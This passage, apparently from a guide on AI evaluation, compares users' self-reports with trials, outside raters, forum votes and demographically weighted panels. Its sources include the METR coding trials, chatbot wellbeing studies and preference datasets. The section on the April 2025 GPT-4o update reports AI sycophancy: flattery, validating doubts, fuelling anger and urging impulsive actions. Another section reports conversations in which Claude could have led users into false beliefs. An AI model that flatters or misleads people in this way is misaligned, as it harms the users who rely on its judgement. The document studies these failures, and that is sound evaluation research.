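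These developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their time, even though they knew how long each task took and that they had to fix the AI's code. They recorded the time for each task themselves, and the 19% figure comes from those records. They could also predict roughly which tasks would be long, as their predictions correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. Most said they had made major changes to clean up the AI's code, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

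Screen recordings suggest a possible reason. When developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Waiting may not feel like work. Some developers also said the work took less effort with AI, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown.

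The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. METR (2026) later gave the confidence interval for the slowdown as 2% to 39%. By a rough calculation, the p-value is about 0.03, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this result would not meet. But the 20% saving that developers estimated is far outside the interval, and even if AI had made no difference, they would have been wrong by 20 percentage points.

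The slowdown may not apply to other programmers or to later AI tools. Becker and colleagues found signs that it arose partly because the developers knew their projects well and the projects were large and old. In an earlier trial at Google, Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 engineers one complex task (*How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). They estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval, so an engineer in that trial who reported a 20% saving could have been right.

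Surveys can't distinguish real time savings from imagined ones. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 162 practitioners estimated how long a one-day task would take with AI, and about 95% reported a gain in productivity. The paper says optimism may have influenced the answers. Many developers would probably have given the same answers whether AI saved them time or only seemed to.

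### Why METR's second trial was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| Developers | Start of trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
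| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part, because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

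For example, suppose AI cuts the time by 60% on half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all the tasks would take equally long without AI. The true saving is 30%, but if she submits only the tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers also failed to finish tasks when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. This made even their time records doubtful, which had been the reliable part of developers' reports in the first trial.

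METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with the developers, and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. The refusals show how much developers wanted AI, but not that it made them faster. Many participants in the first trial also kept using Cursor.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It is also considering having researchers set the tasks, so that developers couldn't hold any back. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but the people who most dislike working without AI would then be even less likely to join.

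### What 349 technical workers reported

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The two effects can differ widely. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of eight, but gain little because the dashboard hardly matters to her project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

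METR has reasons to doubt these figures. Its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two questions that should have produced roughly equivalent answers did not. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

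Still, METR recommends such surveys as a complement to trials because they are cheap, easy for AI companies to run internally, and can cover questions that are hard to answer with a trial. It suggests asking managers about their employees' gains, since managers might give less biased answers than the employees.

### A better mood, but no better month

Only the person herself can say how lonely she feels, but she may misjudge whether a chatbot has changed that. In a trial, researchers can ask participants how lonely they have felt this week and use random assignment to find out whether the chatbot made them less lonely. A self-reported loneliness questionnaire can therefore serve as an outcome measure, because it doesn't ask for participants' opinions of the chatbot.

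A trial can show what an AI system did for people only if it has the right comparison group. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked all 981 participants in their trial to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

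After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers took each person's starting levels into account, but they did not randomly assign the amount of use. The chatbot may have made heavy users lonelier, or people who became lonelier during the month may have turned to it more.

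Voice users did better than text users on loneliness and dependence in comparisons that adjusted for time spent. But voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot, 5.6 to 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Adjusting for time therefore removes part of voice's effect and makes the groups less comparable than they were under random assignment.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely, by altering the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. The five resulting versions ranged from one with cold, formal replies to one whose replies were full of jokes, expressions of feeling and attempts to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to these versions for 5 to 10 minutes of conversation every weekday for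 a month.

After each conversation, participants rated the warmer versions as more engaging than the colder ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale at first and 4 points by the twentieth session. Averaged over the month, the warmer versions also left people in a slightly better mood, by about 2.5 points. Participants rated them no more helpful than the colder ones.

At the end of the month, people who had used the warmer versions had no better emotional health than those who had used the colder ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, it was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small differences. A participant could have judged correctly that a conversation cheered her up that evening and still have been mistaken in expecting a better month.

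The results are weaker evidence on whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Kirk and colleagues also studied 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign people between the two groups. They did randomly assign topics, and people who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed UK politics, although they had enjoyed their first conversations more.

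People grew more attached to the AI even as their enjoyment faded. Those who used the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. To check these reports against behaviour, the researchers let everyone spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the AI. The 44% who did so had reported more sadness about parting than those who did not (65.6 points compared with 35.9), so the sadness ratings reflected something that also influenced people's choices. But the warmer versions did not reliably produce more goodbyes overall, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version.

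### A year of Character.AI

A month may be too short for some effects to appear. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and again about 12 months later, when only 439 (37%) responded.

People who used the chatbots more intensively, relied on them for company or told them more about themselves tended to keep doing so. Those who did these things more at the time of the second survey tended to have lower wellbeing, which the researchers attribute mostly to spending less time with other people in person. This link through in-person contact is small, with a difference of one standard deviation in chatbot use corresponding to a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing.

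The order of events is also unclear, because the measures of chatbot use, in-person contact and wellbeing behind this explanation all come from the second survey. Chatbots may have replaced friends, or unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to chatbots. Unlike Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, the researchers did not assign participants to different conditions.

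The missing 63% make the result harder to interpret. They may not have answered because they had recovered from a lonely period and lost interest in a survey about chatbots, or because they were doing badly and didn't have the energy. The researchers did hear from 108 people who had stopped using Character.AI. Any statistical correction for non-response would need assumptions about the missing people. By comparison, 89% of participants finished the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

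### Approving of a harmful conversation

People can also approve of a conversation because they haven't recognised the harm. *Who's in Charge?* looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which Claude could have led a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act in a way that didn't fit their values. The researchers used a language model to find moderate or severe cases in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated.

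For all three kinds, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The share was again above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory, but well below average when they had acted against their values. In typical cases of the latter, people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then said it didn't sound like them.

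The pattern suggests that people's ratings reflect harm only once they recognise it. A user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but one who has come to believe falsely that the police are watching him may be grateful for the information.

The way the researchers identified these cases may partly explain the pattern. The signs that someone had acted against their values often included regret, and *Who's in Charge?* gives this as the reason for the low ratings. The signs of a new false belief included thanking Claude or saying that everything now made sense, and people who write such things are probably more likely to click thumbs-up.

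The users who clicked are also self-selected, and *Who's in Charge?* cautions that problematic conversations may be more common among theirs than in ordinary use. The comparison average comes from the same group, which helps only if people's clicking habits are similar in both kinds of conversation. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

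### What a randomised trial cannot settle

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the average effect of an AI system, but not its effect on any one person. If the system makes half of a group 20% faster and the other half 20% slower, the average effect is zero, even though everyone who reported a change was right.

A trial also measures only the difference between the conditions it sets up. Becker and colleagues compared allowing developers to use AI with banning it. Developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed, and the researchers found 3 cases of cheating in 54 recordings. The measured effect shrinks as more people in a comparison group secretly use AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this secret use among the main threats to such trials, along with participants dropping out and updates to the AI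 system before the trial ends.

Trials are also limited by the outcome they measure. A programmer may finish sooner because she checked less, and a student may score higher because the chatbot supplied the answer. In both cases, a trial could correctly show that AI improved the measured result without showing that anyone became more capable. Interviews and reports can help researchers choose better outcomes. For example, a trial that measured only time spent would miss a doctor's complaint that she no longer remembers her patients.

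### When a person's own judgement counts most

People care about more than speed and health scores. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, commenting on the 2025 METR trial, suggests that making programmers feel good might be worth a 19% loss of productivity. A programmer who works for herself may reasonably prefer two hours of easier work to an hour and forty minutes of harder work. Her own report is the best evidence available of whether the work felt easier.

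But the developers in that trial thought they were getting both ease and speed, so they did not knowingly give up speed for ease. Their reports of ease deserve to be taken seriously as they stand, but their overall verdict on AI might have changed if they had seen the time records. An employer who pays by the hour might also value the trade differently, and the developers can't decide that for the employer.

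Getting what one asked for can also be part of the benefit. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people first said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only the people who had chosen AI rated its support as better than a human's. An evaluator who surveys only willing users of such a chatbot will therefore get good ratings that may not hold for people who wanted a human but got an AI. The ratings still accurately describe how the support felt to the people who received it.

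*Who's in Charge?* likewise doesn't treat handing over a decision as harmful in itself, and accepts that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. An outsider can check whether a user's new belief about the police is true, but it is mainly for the user to judge whether a message to his sister says what he wanted to say, and he may change his mind after she replies.

People's preferences can also change with use. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally asked for a human. The researchers also analysed a 28-day study of 981 people, the same length and size as the ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues. In that study, preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when conversations became personal. If a user says after a month that she would rather talk to the chatbot, that is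 good evidence of what she wants now, but she may not have had that preference when she started.

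## Do raters and users agree about the same system?

A chatbot conversation can be rated by the user who just had it or by someone who only reads the transcript. Paying readers is easier than reaching users, so it matters whether the two ratings usually match. Several research teams have collected both kinds and found that readers are poor at judging how much a particular user liked a particular conversation, though outsiders can sometimes rank whole systems in nearly the same order as users do.

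### The person in the conversation and the people reading it

In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025), 39 crowd workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B. They talked about an emotional experience of their own in half of the conversations and asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, in the rest. After about 20 messages, they rated on five-point scales how much they liked the conversation and how closely the system's way of speaking resembled theirs, among other things. For 96 of the conversations, three other workers read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they had been the user.

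The readers' average rating was a poor predictor of what the user thought. Its correlation with the user's own liking was 0.14 for the emotional conversations and 0.35 for the informational ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With only about 50 conversations of each kind, the 95% intervals are roughly −0.14 to 0.40 and 0.07 to 0.58, so it is unclear whether readers are better at judging informational conversations. The correlations for whether the system spoke like the user were −0.28 for the emotional conversations and 0.01 for the informational ones.

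In one conversation about a tax return, the user rated the similarity in style 2 out of 5, while the readers rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adapt to a more casual partner, while the readers noticed that the two styles had converged by the end. A simpler explanation may be that the user was irritated and marked everything down, because the system had twice guessed wrongly what happened, with a breezy "huh?" each time. The users' own ratings of style and liking were correlated (0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for informational ones), as they would be if one overall impression affected every answer.

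*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), an older and larger comparison, found a similar gap. It used 1,920 conversations in which crowd workers had acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated the chatbot. The researchers hired other workers to read the conversations and collected three ratings for each. The correlation between the readers' ratings and the participants' ratings was 0.32.

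Some of this gap comes from readers' disagreement with one another. On a measure called Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the readers scored between 0.05 and 0.11, even after the researchers had rejected a quarter of the work for poor quality. Ratings this inconsistent can't correlate strongly with anything. If a single overall rating has a reliability of 0.11, the average of three has a reliability of

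3 × 0.11 / (1 + 2 × 0.11) ≈ 0.27

and its correlation with any other measure can be at most the square root of that, about 0.52. So 0.32 is roughly 60% of the best result that these readers could have achieved. GPT-4, which Svikhnushina and Pu also asked to rate the transcripts, reached 0.58 with detailed instructions. It had not taken part in the conversations either, so hired readers' low scores can't be entirely due to their being outsiders.

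The "users" in both studies were people paid to chat, and in the older study they were playing a part. Someone with a real problem knows more things that aren't in the transcript, such as whether the advice worked, so readers might be even worse at judging real use.

### Guessing another person's taste in films

Outsiders might do better if they knew something about the user. *Standing in Your Shoes* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested this with film recommendations. Sixteen users each rated and briefly reviewed 15 films they had seen. Six recommendation programs then suggested more films, and the users rated those too. After faulty data was removed, 284 ratings of the suggestions remained. Nineteen outside assessors read a user's earlier ratings and reviews and guessed how that user would rate each suggestion on the same five-point scale.

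The assessors guessed the exact rating 32.9% of the time and came within one point 77.8% of the time. Chance accounts for most of the second figure, because both groups gave mainly middling and fairly high ratings. If the assessors had given the same mix of ratings at random, they would have been exactly right about 25% of the time and within one point about 66% of the time. When judged only on whether the user liked the film, meaning a rating of 4 or 5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Averaging three assessors' guesses raised the share of exact matches only to about 36%.

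Yet the assessors' guesses ranked the six programs in the same order as the users' ratings. The researchers resampled the data many times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, depending on how they scored the programs. Rankings based on films that the users had already seen, a common way to test such programs, matched much less well.

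Assessors can misjudge individuals and still rank systems correctly, because a ranking depends only on each system's average, where random errors mostly cancel out. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, would remain in the average.

Lu and colleagues' assessors also had an easy ranking to make, because one program picked films at random and another suggested popular films to everyone. The results were less encouraging in Svikhnushina and Pu's comparison of four chatbots. Readers' and participants' average scores correlated at 0.97, but their rank orders correlated at only 0.61, which could be chance with so few averages to compare. One chatbot that scores far from the others can produce a very high correlation between averages even if readers can't tell the rest apart, and only one chatbot was reliably different from the others in the readers' ratings. Participants' ratings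 also differed between happy and unhappy situations, but this difference did not appear in the readers' ratings.

An evaluator could therefore rely on readers to judge whether a new system is much worse than the old one, after checking for biases the readers share. Readers are a weak substitute for users when two systems are close in quality, and a weaker one when the evaluator wants to know which users a system suits.

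### What people say they value and what they reward

A person's answers can also be inconsistent. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings discussed earlier, participants first scored from 0 to 100 how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. They then wrote prompts, saw up to four models' answers to each opening prompt and rated every answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed 29,347 ratings from 1,396 participants to find out whether people gave higher ratings to answers with the qualities they said they valued.

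If Ana puts factuality above her other priorities and Ben doesn't, a more factual answer should gain more points from Ana than from Ben. The analysis expresses this as

points gained by person i for a quality = β + γ × (i's stated priority for it)

Here β is how much the average participant rewards the quality. If γ is zero, the sliders don't predict what a person will reward, and if it is positive, what people say they value matches their ratings to some degree. The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the quality.

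| How the researchers measured a quality | Example for "factual and informative" | Average γ over seven qualities |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of the text | How many numbers and capitalised words it has per 100 words | 0.00 (standard error 0.09) |
| A mix of twelve text features | Whatever mix best predicted how factual other participants found an answer | 0.33 (0.14) |
| Other people's opinion of the model that wrote the answer | How factual other participants found that model's answers | 0.85 (0.23) |

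On its own, the first row is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because it measures factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words. That count had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer, while longer answers did seem more factual to them. Ana may have rewarded exactly the answers that struck her as factual, and the count would not have shown it.

The last row reflects more than a general liking for good models. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing a person's priority for safety with a model's reputation for creativity, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06. (The 0.93 comes from analysing that measure alone, without the other two.)

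It is still unclear why the third measure works better. It may be closer to what people mean by "factual", or it may simply contain less noise because it averages many people's opinions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these explanations. Models with a good reputation for one quality also tended to have a good reputation for the others, with an average correlation of 0.92, so the qualities were hard to tell apart.

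The match is also weak. A γ of 0.85 means that if one person's priority for a quality is one standard deviation higher than another's, a one-standard-deviation increase in that quality raises their score for an answer by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Answers one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.56 points higher, although the survey hadn't asked about length.

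More specific statements predicted ratings better. After each conversation, participants could write comments, and some asked for shorter or longer answers. A participant who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would be expected to give about 3 points less for extra length than one who never mentioned length. The link remained when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing the ratings they had just given. The software that searched the comments found only about a fifth of such requests, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

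Participants also explained each choice by rating statements such as "I chose this response because it was helpful". These explanations closely matched how helpful they said the answer was, but were only weakly related to measurable features such as length. They are therefore more useful for describing what people perceived than for finding out what caused the perception, because a participant who finds long answers helpful will report the helpfulness and may not notice the length.

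None of this helped much in predicting a person's next choice. A model that ignored individual differences correctly picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time. Adding people's sliders did not detectably improve accuracy, and adding their written requests raised it by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model that still ignored individual differences raised it by 1.11 points. The participants had a median of only six conversations each, so a company with months of someone's comments might learn more.

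### Answers that raters prefer and answers that win votes

Votes on public forums are another kind of preference, expressed without an evaluator asking. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Questions with larger audiences attract more votes, so they compared each answer only with others to the same question and sorted answers into four levels of popularity. A language model then scored a sample for explicit logic, emotional appeal and memorable expression.

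Popular answers were somewhat more expressive than unpopular ones and, if anything, slightly less logical. For subjective questions, for instance, popularity had a correlation of 0.22 with expression and −0.08 with logic. The researchers then asked language models to write answers at each level of popularity, from ignored to viral. The models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning to answers that were meant to be more popular, and logic had a correlation of 0.64 with intended popularity. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI preference", but it describes what language models write when asked for a popular answer, not what human raters like.

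At the end, one hundred university students each judged the same 400 pairs of an AI answer and a real answer to the same question. They chose which answer looked more like a real forum user's and which they would rather like or endorse.

When the AI wrote its answer without further help, a majority thought it looked more human than the real answer in only 6.7% of pairs, but preferred it in 60.4% (95% interval 52% to 68%). Zhang and colleagues also revised some AI answers to remove excessive explanation, which brought them closer to real answers in logic, emotion and expression. Students preferred the revised answers to the real ones in 67.4% of pairs (95% interval 59% to 75%). The intervals overlap, so the revision may have made no difference to preference.

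The students mostly preferred AI answers that, by the paper's measures, did not resemble what forum readers reward. This hints that raters' choices and public votes diverge, but doesn't test it directly. The researchers drew the real answers from all four levels of popularity, so an AI answer that beat one of them did not necessarily beat a popular one. No one posted the AI answers to see how many votes they would get. A better test would show raters two real answers with known vote counts and record how often they pick the more popular one.

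Even a clear gap between the students' choices and forum votes would be hard to attribute to taste alone. The students had to choose between two anonymous answers, while forum readers see whatever the site puts near the top, often know who wrote it, and can scroll past without voting. Votes also favour earlier answers. An operator who wants to predict votes should measure votes, but a high count doesn't show that careful readers would find the answer better.

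### The GPT-4o update, signal by signal

These comparisons may suggest that users know best and outsiders are a cheap substitute. But OpenAI relied on its users when it approved the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the evidence that the company had at each stage:

- *Training.* The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this change and several others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.
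- *Offline evaluations.* The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy.
- *A/B test.* OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users. In such tests, the company looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product. These users seemed to like the update.
- *Expert testers.* Some of the specialists who try out each model before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.
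- *Release.* OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the positive results. It went with the users' reactions and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
- *Public reaction.* Users complained and posted examples online. After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

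The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had partly trained the update to earn thumbs-ups, and the test measured thumbs-ups, among other things. A model trained on a measure will usually do well on it, whether or not its answers have improved in other ways. The test could have confirmed that the training worked, but it was a poor check on whether thumbs-ups were the right target.

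Users' clicks and their reactions in the A/B test favoured the update, but their public complaints counted against it. The testers, who were evaluating the model for OpenAI rather than using it for their own purposes, were closer to the complaints. So a company could not have decided by following the rule "trust users over raters".

Users can rate a reply as soon as they read it, but they may not see a reason to complain until later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy one flattering reply and notice only after several that every idea gets the same praise. Seeing other people's examples probably helped users notice too. A man who is told that his business plan is brilliant can't tell from that reply alone whether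 ChatGPT would say the same of any plan, but he can when strangers post equally warm replies to terrible plans.

The case doesn't prove that the people who approved of the update later changed their minds. OpenAI has not published the A/B test results or the number of complaints, and its account doesn't follow individual users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand had complained, there would have been 500,000 complaints, and most users could still have liked the new version, as the A/B test suggested.

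Even if most users had approved of the model, that would not have shown it was harmless. OpenAI says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief (see the previous section), so approval is weak evidence that this kind of harm is absent. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such behaviour based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results are good.

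### Why the sources disagree, and which to trust

Two judgements of the same system can differ because they come from different people, rest on different information, were made at different times, or answer different questions. An evaluator should find out which of these applies before deciding whom to believe.

People differ in taste and in how they read a situation. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed in their posts with the labels outsiders chose. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A person's own report is better evidence of what they felt or liked than a stranger's guess. Outsiders can help with claims about the average user if they resemble the users. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) found that the choice of evaluators affected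 the results for four chatbots, and advises against using chatbot developers to predict what laypeople would think.

A user knows what she was trying to do and whether the answer worked, but a specialist rater may notice something in it that she would miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles produced more comfort, but the "friend" agreed more often with the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while the "therapist" agreed less and offered more alternative interpretations.

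Lay raters found the different versions about equally helpful and had trouble telling when a reply endorsed the writer's view. A majority of them noticed the endorsement in only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and reported it in 14% of the replies where it was absent. The trained raters are the better source on whether a reply endorses someone's grievance. Their ratings can't show that the endorsement did harm, because the writer may have been right about who was to blame, and Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards.

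When raters and users disagree, an evaluator can test whether the raters lacked information by showing them what the user wanted and what happened next. If their ratings then move towards the user's, missing information explains at least part of the disagreement. If the ratings don't change, the disagreement is more likely to come from a difference in taste or standards.

Conflicting judgements may both be accurate if they were made at different times. A rating given straight after a conversation is good evidence of how the conversation felt, and a report from a month later can include its consequences. The later report isn't necessarily better, since memory fades and other people's complaints can influence it. Asking the same users twice would show whether individuals change their minds, which can't be determined from OpenAI's account.

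Sometimes the two sources differ without contradicting each other, because people were answering different questions. A PRISM participant can sincerely value factual answers in general and still rate a longer answer higher. A student can prefer an answer that would get few votes on Reddit. The evaluator should use responses to the question closest to the decision. For example, ratings of actual answers help predict which answer people will rate highly, while stated priorities show what people want a developer to aim for, even if their own ratings don't always reward it.

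Most comparisons of raters and users mix several possible causes of disagreement. In the study by Numaya and colleagues, the readers were different people from the users, had only the transcript, and had to imagine someone else's reaction instead of reporting their own. A correlation of 0.14 can't show how much each of these differences mattered. To separate them, researchers could have users reread and rate their own transcripts a week later, which keeps the person and the question the same. They could also give one group of readers a note from the user explaining what the user had wanted, and compare that group with readers who saw only the transcript.

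## Which people, situations and failures does each method miss?

Researchers can compare raters with users only when both have answered. Every evaluation also leaves out some people and situations, and some failures that its participants weren't in a position to notice. Closing one of these gaps doesn't close the others. A panel of raters can represent a whole country but spend its time asking about recipes and football. Hospital patients can report dozens of errors in their notes even when none of the reports come from people who need an interpreter.

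### Raters who match the population

Visitors to a public comparison site are self-selected. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of Chatbot Arena conversations. English prompts made up 76.3% of them, compared with English's estimated 25.9% share among the world's internet users. The votes therefore provide little evidence about answers in most other languages. The gap doesn't show who voted, since many people whose first language isn't English still write to chatbots in English.

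An evaluator can choose the raters instead. For the HUMAINE project, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models. They recruited separately for 22 groups, each defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two unnamed models. They then chose the better model, or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities. Each comparison produced five judgements, so the total of 119,890 judgements comes from about 24,000 comparisons.

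Recruiting by group brings in enough people from small groups, but then those groups count for too much in a plain average. Researchers correct for this by weighting. Suppose 80 raters under 55 and 20 raters aged 55 or over compare models A and B. A gets 48 of the younger votes (60%) and 6 of the older ones (30%), so it wins by 54 to 46. If 40% of the country's adults are 55 or over, each older vote should count 0.40 / 0.20 = 2 times, and each younger vote 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 times. A's weighted total is

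48 × 0.75 + 6 × 2 = 48 out of 100

and B wins.

HUMAINE applies the weights to estimated scores instead of single votes. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties gives each AI model a general score, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The population score is then

general score + (average age adjustment + average ethnic adjustment + average political adjustment) / √3

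where each average counts a group in proportion to its share of the population. (Neither country's census asks about party, so the political shares must come from another source.) Because the adjustments simply add up, this method would miss a taste peculiar to young Conservatives unless it also showed up among young people or Conservatives in general.

Weighting assumes that the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. In the invented example, 20 people represent every older adult in the country, and doubling their votes doesn't make them more typical. People over 55 who do online studies for pay are probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, and weighting by census data can't correct for that difference.

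Age made the largest difference in HUMAINE. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences are due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change could move them several places. But chance affects the rankings for all three characteristics, so it probably doesn't explain why age made the largest difference.

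Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model for the population as a whole, and it also came first among older people in both countries. Someone choosing a model for the general public could have ignored the differences between groups, but someone choosing one for students would have needed to consider them.

All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to participants and so stands to gain from the conclusion that evaluators need carefully recruited raters. They have released the data, so others can check the analysis. But they didn't compare their participants with people recruited in another way, so the study can't show how well Prolific's members represent the public. The groups also aren't divided by gender, education or income, and they cover only two countries.

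### Diverse raters, similar answers

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement may want religious comfort, but if every answer on the screen is secular, they can only pick the one they dislike least, and the data will record a preference for secular comfort.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this might happen. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for them, using nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers had prepared three of the answers to express different values, for example one traditional, one secular and one in between. The fourth was a language model's ordinary answer.

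People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and almost all of the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of the people's scores fell within the range that the models covered.

That figure may exaggerate the mismatch. A participant who clicked at random would end up near the middle of both scales and would probably count as someone whose values the models had missed. The researchers also chose requests and answers that would bring out differences in values, and they used GPT-4o to place the models' answers on the scales. Still, the models' answers varied much less than people's choices, which limits what a preference dataset can record. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers from the same model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average.

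PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings, has this weakness even though its roughly 1,400 raters are demographically balanced and its answers come from 21 models. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open dataset of its kind before their own. But when they used its answers to train models towards traditional values, standard training methods had little effect because so few of the answers expressed those values.

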